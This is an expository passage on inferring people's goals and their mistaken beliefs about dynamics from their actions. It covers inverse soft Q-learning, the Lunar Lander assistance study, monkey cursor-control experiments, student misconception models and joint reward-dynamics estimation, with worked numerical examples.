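Suppose one person in ten has the boat's buttons swapped, and everyone presses the button they think is better 90% of the time. An experimenter asks someone to take the boat to A three times, and each time they press right, which really leads to B. Someone who has the buttons swapped does this with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and someone who has them right does it with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The odds in favour of swapped buttons are therefore

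0.1 × 0.729 : 0.9 × 0.001 = 81 : 1,

which is a probability of 98.8%. The first wrong press alone raises it from 10% to 50%, and the second to 90%.

The person now makes three trips to a dock of their own choosing and presses left each time. The learner considers the two goals equally likely beforehand:

| Goal | Belief about the buttons | Probability before the new trips | Probability of three left presses | Product |
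|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.006 | 0.729 | 0.0044 |
| A | swapped | 0.494 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| B | correct | 0.006 | 0.001 | under 0.0001 |
| B | swapped | 0.494 | 0.729 | 0.3601 |

The two rows for B make up 98.6% of the total. Without the known trips, the learner would give B a probability of only 10% after the same three presses and would send the boat to the wrong dock.

The learner cannot tell from the known trips why the person pressed the wrong button, because the log still determines only the product g × b × β (goal, belief about the buttons, rationality parameter). Knowing g on the first trips gives the learner b × β, here −2.2, which is enough to work out g on the later ones. A person who has the buttons mixed up and a person with a negative β both press left when they want B. The difference matters if the machine explains the controls, because only the first person will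 then steer correctly.

Both stages must also happen before the person discovers their mistake. If they saw where the boat went on the known trips, they would correct their belief, and the learner would still take "left" to mean they wanted B when it now meant they wanted A.

Inference from the known trips also requires that the person really pursue the assigned goal, and a small doubt about this limits how much can be learned. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the person prefers B and steers there whatever the experimenter asks. Three wrong presses then raise the probability of swapped buttons to only 67%, and further trips of the same kind can never raise it above 68%.

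### Inverse soft Q-learning

A trip across the harbour takes one press. In most tasks a person makes many choices in a row, and a wrong belief about the controls also distorts their view of everything that comes later. Reddy and colleagues deal with this using an algorithm they call *inverse soft Q-learning*. It assumes that the person is noisily rational and that their Q values obey the *soft Bellman equation*:

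Q(s, a) = expected value, under T, of [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

V(s) = ln (sum over all actions of exp Q(s, a)).

T is the person's internal dynamics and s′ is the next state they expect. The equation is "soft" because V(s), the value of being in a state, depends on all the available actions, not just the best one. If two actions are worth 10 and 0, V is 10.00005, barely more than the better action. If they are worth 1 and 0, V is 1.31, which is more than either, because the model includes a small bonus for the person varying their choices. The same formula gives the value of entering the last working year in the earlier example about women's incomes, where staying at home is worth 0.

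The usual way to learn dynamics is to take each recorded state and action and fit a model that predicts the recorded next state. That recovers the real dynamics. The state the person expected to reach is missing from the log, so Reddy and colleagues infer it from the person's choices:

1. Record the person's actions on several training tasks whose reward functions are known.
2. Give each task its own table or neural network of Q values, because the rewards differ, but use a single T for all of them.
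3. Measure how improbable the recorded actions are under those Q values.
4. Measure how far the Q values are from satisfying the soft Bellman equation with the current T. The gap for a state and action is the *Bellman error*, δ(s, a).
5. Adjust the Q values and T together to make the total cost as small as possible.

The cost is

−(sum of ln P(a | s) over all recorded actions) + (ρ/2) × (sum of δ(s, a)² over all states, actions and tasks).

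The second term is a penalty weighted by ρ. Ideally every δ would be exactly zero, but that constraint is difficult to impose on a neural network.

The docks show how the two terms work together. The known goal is A, the person has pressed right three times, and ρ is 1. To leave β out of the formula, let the wanted dock be worth ln 9, or 2.2:

| Belief in T | Q(left), Q(right) | Misfit to the presses | Penalty | Total cost |
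|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.2, 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Correct | 0, 2.2 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Swapped | 0, 2.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the middle row, the Q values match the presses but contradict the belief they are supposed to come from. Only the penalty rules out this combination. With ρ = 0.002, the penalty would be about 0.01, and the learner would hardly distinguish the middle row from the bottom one. Reddy and colleagues used that value in two of their experiments, but their penalty summed errors over many more states and tasks. One referee of their paper called the penalty method simple but rather inefficient and unstable.

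If the state is continuous, like the position of a spacecraft, it is impossible to add up the errors over every state. Reddy and colleagues instead check the equation at a sample of states that a player reaches by acting at random. They also assume that the person expects a single definite outcome from each action, so they don't need to average over possible next states. The same referee pointed out that people do seem to account for uncertainty.

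### Why one known task is not enough

Even with a known goal, several beliefs usually explain the same actions. Suppose the only training task is to reach a target at the right-hand end of a corridor, and the person keeps pressing "right". They may believe that each press moves them one square. The presses fit just as well if they believe, at every square, that the next press will take them straight to the target.

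Reddy and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the inferred dynamics lead to the best possible state whatever the person does, so no action could be a mistake. Under noisy rationality, all actions would then be equally good and the person's choices would be random. A belief that only the buttons they pressed lead to the target should therefore fit their choices better. Neither belief is useful for inferring a goal on the next task.

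More training tasks help because the inferred beliefs must explain the person's actions toward several goals at once. If a person presses "right" for every target to their right, near or far, they can't believe that one press leads straight to all of those targets. A belief that each press moves them one step to the right would explain all the presses. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the correct internal dynamics are then usually too difficult to learn.

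Their other remedy is to assume that the person's beliefs are a rearrangement of things that can really happen. They call this the *action-intent prior*:

T(s′ | s, a) = sum over a* of T_real(s′ | s, a*) × f(a* | s, a).

Here a* is the action the person would have taken if they had known the real dynamics, and f(a* | s, a) is the probability that they meant a* when they pressed a. The learner then fits f in place of T. For someone who mixes up the docks' buttons, f assigns probability 1 to "right" when they press left. The prior rules out any false belief that is more than a mix-up between real actions, such as the belief that a button takes the boat somewhere no button can take it.

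### Carrying out the expected step

Once a machine knows a person's internal dynamics, it can help them without inferring their goal. Reddy and colleagues treat the person's intention at each moment as the next state they expect to reach. The machine predicts what the person expects their input to do, then carries out the action whose real effect is closest to that expectation. At the docks, the person with swapped buttons presses left and expects to arrive at B, so the machine presses right. Formally, the machine picks the action that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expected and real distributions over the next state. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

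If the machine can make every step turn out as the person expects, a plan that suits their beliefs will work. This fails when the real dynamics allow no similar outcome. A machine can't make tyres grip on ice, so the speed a driver wants at the start of a bend is a poor guide if it depends on that grip. The machine also carries out bad plans as intended, so the cook who starts the fish too early would still have it ready too early.

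### Tests on simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid, where each of the 49 squares can be the target and so provides a separate task. The simulated user has four buttons that should move them up, down, left and right, but mixes up which button does what. One user mixed them up in the same way everywhere. Another could mix them up differently from place to place, so that they might think "left" moves them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

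The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks, and consistent scrambling was much easier to learn than varying scrambling. The action-intent prior improved accuracy for the first user, whose belief is the sort of mix-up the prior describes, but had mixed effects for the second.

It would be odd for a user to press "left", move down, and still believe a thousand demonstrations later that "left" means left. One referee asked how Reddy and colleagues had collected these demonstrations. If the user saw whole trajectories, they should have learned what the buttons do, and their errors would then come from being unable to choose the right button in time. The alternative was to ask for one action at a time without showing its effect. A simulated user can hold a false belief indefinitely, so the grid experiment tests whether the algorithm recovers a fixed belief but provides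 little evidence about whether people's beliefs stay fixed.

The mistake in the second simulation is closer to one that people make. A user steers a point with four arrow keys across a square one unit wide. Each press changes the point's velocity by 0.01 per step, and the point keeps moving until a press in the other direction slows it. The user believes there is no inertia and that each press moves the point by 0.01. After ten presses to the right from a standstill, they expect the point to have moved 0.10, but it has moved 0.45 and is still going. The simulated users made the point oscillate around the target or steered it out of the square.

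From 49 tasks, the algorithm recovered the user's belief that velocity does not persist and that the keys control it directly. With assistance based on this belief, the user tended to go straight to the target. The action-intent prior could not have represented this mistake, because in the real dynamics no key changes the point's position within the same step. The algorithm could represent it because the researchers described the dynamics with eight numbers, and one setting of those numbers matched the user's false belief. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that all their models for continuous tasks had few parameters, and that larger models would need stronger restrictions than those they propose.

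The third simulation included the second stage of the procedure, inferring an unknown goal. The users moved around the 7 by 7 grid with consistently scrambled buttons. Suppose one of them wants to reach the right-hand edge and believes the "up" button moves them right. A standard IRL method would infer from their upward movement that they like the top of the grid. If the method instead uses the beliefs learned in the first stage, it treats each press of "up" as an attempt to move right.

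Reddy and colleagues tested each inferred reward function by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much of the user's true reward that policy collected. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user knows the real dynamics, failed to learn the rewards. The same method learned them accurately when it used the user's inferred beliefs about the dynamics instead. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

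Another referee found the comparison with standard IRL unfair, because the two methods make different assumptions and the users' beliefs were badly wrong by design. The referee also asked what would happen if the beliefs were only slightly wrong. The answer affects whether the first stage is worth doing, since each task with a known goal takes some of the demonstrator's time.

### The Lunar Lander study

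In the study with people, participants played the Lunar Lander game and steered as though gravity were weaker than it was. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave Reddy and colleagues nine tasks with known goals. The reward function gave a large bonus for landing between two flags, a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

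The 12 players read the rules and practised for 9 to 18 episodes. Each then played 45 episodes alone and 45 with assistance, and the researchers balanced the order so that general improvement at the game would not favour either condition. For players who had assistance first, the researchers inferred the internal dynamics from the unassisted play of earlier participants. They later fitted a model to each player's own unassisted episodes and checked that it was the same.

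The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The researchers could only run the game forward and had no formula to fit, so they drew 100 random combinations of the settings and inferred how much weight to give each combination. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so they then varied it alone. The speed that best explained the players' actions was slower than the real one. A slower game has weaker forces and gentler motion, which fits the impression that the players underestimated gravity.

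Players landed successfully far more often with assistance (F(1, 11) = 109.58) and crashed far less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33), with p below 0.0001 for both. With 12 people and two conditions, these F values mean that the average improvement was about three times the standard deviation of the individual improvements, so the benefit was not due to a few players. With assistance, the craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players switched between engines more often, taking 84 actions per minute instead of 18.

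The players' agreement with statements about the game, on the same 1-to-7 scale as before, also rose:

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |

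All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The gap between the last two statements was about two points without assistance and almost disappeared with it. On average, players still disagreed with the statement that they hadn't crashed, so they still failed often with assistance.

The researchers could be fairly confident that the players shared the main goal, because even without assistance, players rated the statement "I understood how to complete the task" 6.42 on average. It is less clear that the players cared about speed and tilt as much as the reward function implied. If a player made a steep approach because they did not mind the tilt, the algorithm would have to treat the approach as a mistake about the physics or as random error.

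### What the slower game may mean

Nobody can directly check a person's internal model of the dynamics, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as evidence that they inferred the players' beliefs accurately. However, the same assistance could help players who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly.

Suppose a craft falls at 10 metres per second and needs 5 metres to brake. A player who knows this but presses the button 0.2 seconds late fires the engine at 3 metres and crashes. A player with instant reactions who thinks 3 metres is enough also fires at 3 metres and crashes. The log records the same press at the same height in both cases. The algorithm does not model delayed reactions, so it must attribute the late press to the player's beliefs or to random choice.

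The slower game fits this second explanation well. Without assistance, the players switched actions about once every three seconds. The craft drifts a long way between presses in a fast game but only a little in a slow one, so infrequent pressing looks closer to optimal if the game is assumed to be slow. That assumption also leads the machine to choose actions that keep the craft's movement gentle, which gives a slow player more time. Every player's own data produced the same model, which could mean that people share an intuition about gravity, but we would also expect this if they share ordinary human reaction times. Reddy and colleagues themselves attribute the unassisted crashes partly to the game's fast pace.

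Players made 84 actions per minute with assistance, which shows that they could physically press much faster than 18 times per minute. But they may have needed longer to decide what to press when the craft was moving quickly. A cleaner test would pause the game and ask for the next action with no time limit. Players with false beliefs would still choose badly, while those who were merely slow would choose well.

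Reddy and colleagues offer a third possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much mental effort. Explaining the physics to such a person would not improve their play.

A fourth explanation is that the players misjudged the state of the craft. Reddy's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, separates beliefs about what actions do from beliefs about the current situation. In another Lunar Lander study in the thesis, also with 12 users, an assistant changed what the players saw but not their controls. It learned how each player estimated the craft's tilt and typically exaggerated the tilt indicator by an amount fitted to that player. The players then kept the craft more level. Two quite different accounts of what players get wrong have therefore led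 to useful assistance, so it is hard to treat an assistant's success as proof of either.

Which account is right may not matter for assistance in the same game, but it matters when the learner uses the inferred beliefs in the second stage. If the players are slow but the learner infers that they misjudge gravity, it will misinterpret their behavior on any task that gives them time to think.

The study did not reach that second stage. Players knew the goal throughout, and the assistance did not depend on inferring one. A referee suggested adding a different objective in the same game, such as hovering. The learner could then have used the beliefs it learned from the landings to infer from a player's flying that they wanted to hover. Without such a test, the only evidence that inferred beliefs lead to the right reward function comes from simulated users, who were designed to have no flaws except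 mistaken beliefs.

### Monkeys steering a cursor

Earlier research on brain–machine interfaces inferred internal dynamics from known goals and accounted for reaction delays. In these experiments, electrodes record the activity of a few dozen neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, and a formula turns that activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen. The experimenters write the formula and set the target, so they know both the real dynamics and the goal exactly.

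Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, developed a method that jointly estimates a monkey's internal model of a cursor's dynamics, its ongoing prediction of the cursor's position, and the delay before it sees the cursor move. In one monkey, the inferred dynamics differed from the real ones and explained the recorded neural signals significantly better than the real ones did. Reddy and colleagues point out that this method is limited to linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and that their own doesn't assume a sensory delay. Leaving out the delay may be a weakness of their method for Lunar Lander.

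Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, applied the idea to two monkeys that had learned to hit 16 targets with a success rate of nearly 100%. Signals about a new target took 100 milliseconds to appear in one monkey's recorded activity and 133 in the other's. The monkeys nevertheless aimed from where the cursor was at that moment, and not from where they had last seen it, so they must have been predicting its position. The method reconstructs this prediction:

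1. Start from the last cursor position and velocity the monkey could have seen.
2. Apply the candidate internal dynamics to the neural commands issued since then, which gives the position the monkey believes the cursor has reached.
3. Work out the direction in which the monkey believes its latest command will move the cursor.
4. Choose the internal dynamics that make this direction point at the target as consistently as possible.

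The inferred beliefs accounted for about 65% of the cursor's directional errors. For instance, a command that sent the cursor 20 degrees wide of the target would typically miss by about 7 degrees under the monkey's inferred beliefs. Some cursor paths wandered so much that the monkey seemed to have lost interest, but under those beliefs its neural commands pointed at the target throughout. Golub and colleagues measured this on trials they had not used for fitting, and did not give the model the target's position when calculating its predictions.

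They also tested whether random variation in neural activity could produce the same result. They simulated monkeys with accurate beliefs and added noise with the same statistics as in the recordings. The simulated monkeys' errors were larger when measured through the inferred beliefs than through the real dynamics, the opposite of what the real monkeys showed. This tests the noise explanation more directly than anything in the Lunar Lander study.

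The published referee comments on *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* also raise the objection that some patterns of neural activity may be easier to produce than others. A monkey might know the controls and still make errors because the ideal pattern is hard to produce. Golub and colleagues found that the monkeys could move the cursor in practically every direction, with gaps between directions usually under a quarter of a degree. So the monkeys could probably produce a suitable pattern, but some patterns may still have taken more effort than others.

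A further experiment better supports the belief interpretation. In 36 sessions with one monkey, the researchers changed the formula so that the cursor responded differently to some of the neurons. The inferred internal dynamics gradually moved towards the new formula, and moved back when the researchers restored the old one. A fixed difference in how easy the patterns are to produce would not change with the formula. Some mismatch remained after the monkey had adapted, and that part could still come from effort.

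The monkey's beliefs were stable while the formula stayed the same and started to change when the formula changed. Beliefs inferred from known-goal tasks can therefore become outdated. If a robot's software changed after a learner had inferred the operator's beliefs, the learner would need to infer them again from known-goal tasks.

Golub and colleagues could not find the false beliefs from the cursor's movements alone. When they fitted the method to the cursor's velocity without the neural activity, the inferred dynamics did not substantially reduce the errors and sometimes increased them. In the chain from goal to outcome, the neural pattern is the executed action and the cursor's movement is the outcome. Many different patterns produce the same movement, and the monkey's beliefs are about the patterns. Someone collecting demonstrations on a robot should therefore record the operator's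 inputs as well as the robot's path.

### Students' misconceptions

Teachers do a version of the first stage every day. They know what a pupil is trying to do, and they use the pupil's steps to work out what the pupil has misunderstood. *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012) does this with Bayes' rule. It lists the possible beliefs about what each action does, gives each a prior probability that can reflect how common the misconception is, and uses noisy rationality as the likelihood. The calculation is the same as in the docks example, but with more possible actions and longer plans.

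The model was tested on 25 people who learned to control a spaceship by pressing buttons. Each button moved the ship a fixed distance, usually in one particular direction and otherwise in a random one. In some phases, participants pressed buttons and watched what happened. In six others, they had to enter a flight plan, a whole series of presses to take the ship from one place to another. They could also use on-screen menus to state what they thought each button did. The belief to which the model gave the highest probability matched the stated belief for 73% of the flight plans. When a plan was ambiguous, the model tended to spread its probability over all the beliefs that fitted.

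This is a better check on people's beliefs than the Lunar Lander study because the researchers could compare each inference with what the person said. People also wrote out their flight plans in advance, so slow reactions are an unlikely source of error. But the task was much simpler than flying, and the model included only a short list of possible beliefs about each button. Reddy and colleagues describe their algorithm as more general because it does not need a discrete set of candidates, although for Lunar Lander they also chose among 100 sampled settings.

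Rafferty and colleagues also analysed an educational game in which 127 students from seven schools played a microbe that needs the right numbers of mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. The model used each student's purchases to infer how many they thought were ideal. These estimates predicted the students' scores on a later test. Ability was highest among students who seemed to favour moderate numbers, as expected, since having too many wastes resources in the game. The test measured general understanding of the content, so it supports the inferred beliefs only indirectly.

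*Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), a longer article on the same approach, describes two laboratory experiments in which the model inferred people's beliefs roughly as accurately as human observers did. Human observers are a sensible standard because some plans fit several beliefs, so no one could reliably tell from those plans which belief a person held.

Some recent systems diagnose misconceptions without a model of planning. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a machine learning competition to classify students' mathematical errors, which attracted over 1,850 teams and nearly 40,000 submissions. The best entries scored above 0.94 on a measure that gives full credit when the correct label is the first of three guesses, and partial credit when it is second or third. Such a classifier can recognise a familiar error, and it is probably easier to apply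 to thousands of pupils than a model of each pupil's planning. But it doesn't predict what the pupil will do when the goal changes, and the second stage depends on that prediction.

The two-stage procedure also needs a cooperative demonstrator. One referee doubted that inferring goals would be the most useful application of Reddy and colleagues' method, because it requires a person who is willing to demonstrate several assigned tasks, whose beliefs are substantially wrong, and whose goal on another task is unknown. The referee also asked how, outside a game, anyone would get a person to pursue a reward function written by a researcher. Recordings of past behaviour usually contain no assigned tasks, so the learner has to estimate the goal and the beliefs together.

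## Estimating goals and mistaken beliefs together

A learner may have a log of every turn a delivery company's drivers took last year but not know the drivers' goals. They may have wanted to finish early, save fuel or avoid a junction they hate, and some of them were wrong about which roads were slow. The learner has to estimate both the reward function R and the internal dynamics T from the same actions.

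Bayes' rule still applies, with pairs of R and T in place of reward functions:

P(R, T | D) ∝ P(R, T) × (product over all recorded steps of P(a | s; R, T)).

The last factor is the noisy-rationality model, with Q values from the soft Bellman equation for that R and T. The likelihood omits the recorded outcomes because the real dynamics produce them regardless of what the person wants or believes, so only the person's choices give evidence about their beliefs.

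### Why the prior decides so much

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this likelihood cannot in general separate R from T without assumptions about the prior. Take any R and T that explain the behaviour, and let V be the values they give to the states. Now replace T with any other dynamics T′. The reward function

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ × (expected V under T′ − expected V under T)

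makes up the difference exactly. Every Q value stays the same, and so does the probability of every action.

Suppose a walker can go home by a main road or by a shortcut through a wood. Being home is worth 10, being lost is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The main road always leads home but has an effort penalty of 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. In reality, the shortcut leads home only 30% of the time. The walker has a β of 1 and takes the shortcut on 77% of days, so they value it at 7.2, which is 1.2 more than the road.

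The walker may believe that the shortcut leads home 80% of the time, which makes it worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 to them. Or they may know that the real figure is 30% and get 4.5 from enjoying the wood, which makes the shortcut worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. Any believed probability p fits the log if the enjoyment is worth 7.2 − 9p. But a machine that has the real figure should advise the over-optimistic walker to take the main road and let the one who enjoys the wood take the shortcut.

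The likelihood is the same for all these pairs, so the prior picks the winner. Suppose the learner's prior for the enjoyment is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and its prior for the belief is a normal distribution centred on the real 30%:

| Standard deviation of the prior on the belief | Most probable belief | Most probable enjoyment | Better route for this walker |
|---|---|---|---|
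| 3 points | 31% | 4.4 | Shortcut |
| 10 points | 38% | 3.7 | Shortcut |
| 30 points | 62% | 1.6 | Main road |

More recorded walks would pin down the figure of 77% more precisely but would not change the table.

The proof lets the reward depend on the action as well as the state. If the learner assumes that the walker cares only about where they end up, the enjoyment must be 0 and the belief must be 80%. That assumption settles the question, but the learner will then mistake any enjoyment of the wood for a false belief about it.

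How people judge each other may help in choosing a sensible prior. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their choices, and showed the same choices to human participants. Like the model, the participants explained some choices as systematic departures from the best behaviour, and seemed to allow for these departures when judging what the person liked. This supports the model as an account of how people judge each other, but the participants could all be wrong in the same way.

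### Fitting reward and dynamics at once

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the problem with three unknowns: the reward function, the dynamics the person believes in, and the real dynamics. They need the real dynamics because they do not assume that the learner knows how the environment works. Each recorded step therefore adds two factors to their likelihood. The probability of the action depends on the reward and the beliefs, and the probability of the outcome depends only on the real dynamics. The fitting works as follows:

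1. Make a first estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions.
2. Compute the soft Q values for the current reward and beliefs, and from them the probability of each action.
3. Work out how a small change in each parameter would change each Q value.
4. Change all the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the recorded actions and outcomes more probable, and return to step 2.

Herman and colleagues prove that the calculations in steps 2 and 3 each converge to a single answer, but they do not prove that only one reward function and one set of beliefs fit the data.

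The method is attractive because a demonstrator's choices can fill gaps in the data. Demonstrators rarely go where they expect to do badly, so the log contains few transitions from those places. If someone always walks around a forest, their detours are evidence that walking through it is unreliable, even if the log contains no steps inside it.

The experiments used a grid laid over a satellite image. A simulated traveller moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in the forest, so it had to choose between short cuts through the trees and longer, more reliable routes. Herman and colleagues compared their joint method with two others that estimated the dynamics from recorded transitions alone. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations to reach a good model, and its estimate of the dynamics was closer to the truth. It also did better when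 the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second map.

In these experiments the traveller knew the real dynamics, and the method used the same parameters for the traveller's beliefs and for reality. The results show that the traveller's choices help to estimate how the world works, but they do not test whether the method can detect a false belief. The reward had only two weights, one for the brightness of a square in the image and one for the goal, and all forest squares shared the same dynamics. With so few parameters, the method had little ability to attribute a detour to a dislike of particular squares.

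### A prior on how accurate the beliefs are

Wei and colleagues put their assumption about the person's beliefs into a single number, λ:

P(R, T) ∝ (product of T(s′ | s, a) over all recorded transitions)^λ.

A belief gets a higher prior probability if it predicts what happened in the log. At λ = 0 its accuracy has no effect on the prior, and as λ grows the prior pushes the estimated beliefs towards the real dynamics. Suppose the walker took the shortcut 20 times and got home six times. The prior probability of believing that the shortcut works 30% of the time is then higher than that of believing it works 80% of the time, by a factor of 1.01 if λ is 0.001, about 340 if λ is 0.5, and more than 10⁵⁰ if λ is 10.

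With λ = 1, the learner maximises the same quantity that Herman and colleagues maximised in their experiments, where one set of dynamics had to explain both the choices and the outcomes. Wei and colleagues liken Herman's algorithm to their own with λ = 0.001. This comparison fits the general version of Herman's algorithm, in which the beliefs have their own parameters, but not the version that Herman and colleagues tested.

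This prior covers only the beliefs. If the reward can depend freely on the action, the size of λ does not affect the best estimate for the walker. Any λ above 0 gives a belief of exactly 30% and an enjoyment of 4.5, because that pair fits the choices perfectly and has the highest prior. The learner will therefore attribute every odd choice to taste. The size of λ matters when the reward function is less flexible.

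Wei and colleagues illustrated this with a 5 by 5 grid in which a simulated demonstrator travelled from the lower left corner to the upper right, and the reward depended only on the square. From 100 recorded journeys they inferred how much each square attracted the demonstrator, as shares that add up to 1. The true share of the goal was 1. They also ran a learner that first estimated the dynamics from the recorded transitions and then held them fixed while it inferred the reward:

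| Learner | Share on the goal | Share on the goal and the two squares next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics first, then reward | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

(Wei and colleagues call the learner in the top row "two-stage", but unlike the procedure in the previous section it uses no task with a known goal.)

All four learners gave the goal the highest reward of any square. With λ = 0.001, the learner also placed much of the reward far from the goal and inferred that the person believed diagonal moves were possible, which the grid does not allow. Most of these imagined moves pointed towards the goal. The learner can make a recorded action more probable by raising the reward along the route or by inferring that the person believed the action led somewhere better. A weak prior lets it do both, so the inferred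 beliefs are too optimistic.

Wei and colleagues did not give this demonstrator any false beliefs, so a prior that favoured accurate beliefs was bound to help. If the demonstrator had wrongly believed that diagonal moves were possible, a large λ would have pushed the learner's estimates away from the truth.

The prior also changes the policy that a machine learns. It only applies to transitions in the log, so the machine can adjust the dynamics freely away from the demonstrated routes. Wei and colleagues show that when λ is large, the fitting raises the reward of the recorded behaviour and lowers the reward that the machine's own policy could get in the estimated dynamics. Unrecorded routes then seem to give little reward, so the machine stays close to what it has seen. This is useful when there are few demonstrations. Wei and colleagues tested two algorithms on three simulated walking and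 running robots, with ten demonstrations and three sets of background data for each robot. Their algorithms beat the alternatives in six of the nine tests, came very close to the best in two and clearly lost in one.

These dynamics aren't reliable evidence of the person's beliefs, though. The estimated danger of an unvisited route comes from the fitting and doesn't show that the person was afraid of it. The machine also plans with the estimated beliefs, so if they are false and the learner has inferred them correctly, the machine will repeat the person's mistakes. To help a mistaken person, it would have to plan again with the inferred reward and the real dynamics. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

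### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists have a more restrictive approach. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, start from the idea that an animal can be rational without being optimal, because it does what is best according to its own, possibly flawed, model of the world. They describe the animal by a short list of numbers that covers the dynamics it believes in, the noise it expects in its senses, and the value it puts on rewards and costs. The list is the only unknown:

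1. Define a family of tasks that share the same structure and differ only in these numbers.
2. Train a single neural network to act well in the whole family. Each practice episode uses new values for the numbers, which the network receives as input along with its current estimate of the situation.
3. Take the recorded behaviour of a real animal and guess its numbers.
4. Nobody recorded what the animal saw, so simulate plausible sensations and work out what it would have believed after each one, given the current guess.
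5. Adjust the numbers to make the animal's recorded actions as probable as possible, on average over these simulations, and return to step 4.

Training takes a long time but happens only once. Each new guess about the reward or the beliefs then needs only another run of the network, whereas the other methods in this section have to solve the planning problem again.

In the test task, a player in a virtual world tries to catch a "firefly", a target that appears briefly on the ground. The player steers towards its remembered position, judging their own movement from the ground flowing past, and earns a reward for stopping close enough. An earlier paper with the same title, by Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), reports that the method recovered the numbers describing simulated players to within the error expected from the limited data.

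An invented example shows how the family makes this possible. Two players face targets 2 and 4 metres away. One believes they travel 25% faster than they do and learns little about their speed from the moving ground, so they stop at 1.6 and 3.2 metres. The other knows their speed but saves effort by stopping at the near edge of the rewarded zone, 0.6 metres short of the target, so they stop at 1.4 and 3.4 metres. The two explanations are easy to tell apart from these stopping points if the family contains no others. If the family also included players who accept larger misses for farther targets, a player with accurate beliefs could stop at 1.6 and 3.2 metres as well.

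Daptardar and colleagues say that finding the reward and the dynamics together is generally an ill-posed problem, but they can solve it because their model is sufficiently constrained. They also warn that a good fit to real data does not show that the animal belongs to the family they model. Wei and colleagues add that the method requires knowing in advance which tasks to train on, which rules it out for many settings.

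Researchers have since applied the method to real players. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) used it on monkeys that steered with a joystick, and inferred where they thought they were, how uncertain they were and how much noise they assumed in their senses. Researchers have also used it to study unusual sensorimotor behaviour in people with autism. In both cases the experimenters designed the task and so knew the main goal, and the fit only had to find the player's private costs and beliefs. Nobody knows a monkey's true beliefs, so these fits cannot be checked against them as the fits to simulated players could.

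### Demonstrators who learn while being watched

All these methods assume that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout the recording. People usually learn from seeing the results of their actions, and this can make their goal easier to infer.

Suppose that the person at the two docks now sees every arrival, corrects a wrong belief at once, and presses the button they think is better 90% of the time. Someone who wants B but believes the buttons are swapped usually presses left, arrives at A, and then presses right. Someone who wants A and knows the controls usually presses left both times. The probability of a left press followed by a right press is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the person who wants B and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the person who wants A. This sequence therefore favors the person who wants B by 9 to 1, whereas the two would behave identically if their beliefs were fixed. Learning from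 arrivals does not help distinguish the person who wants A from someone with a negative β who wants B, knows the controls and usually picks the worse button, because both usually keep pressing left.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, turn this into a general method. For each candidate reward function, the learner runs a simulated person whose Q values all start at zero:

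1. Compute how probable the next recorded attempt is for this simulated person, and update the probability of the candidate reward function.
2. Work out what rewards the attempt would have brought if the candidate were correct.
3. Let the simulated person update their Q values from those rewards, and go on to the next attempt.

The learner requires a record of what the person experienced and a model of how they learn from it, but not the dynamics they believed in at any point.

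In one example, a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time. Someone who knows these odds has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know the odds and gets an apple from one action tends to repeat it if they like apples and switch if they don't, so their choices are evidence of their preference.

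Giles and Chan compared demonstrators who were still learning a 5 by 5 grid with demonstrators who already knew it. The grid had a hole and two rewarding squares, and the 25 possible reward functions were equally likely a priori. The learners revealed more about their reward when β = 2, while the knowledgeable demonstrators revealed more when β = 10. In small random environments, a learner's single attempts were less informative than an expert's, but the whole series was more informative, probably because a learner's reactions cover many routes while an expert repeats the best one.

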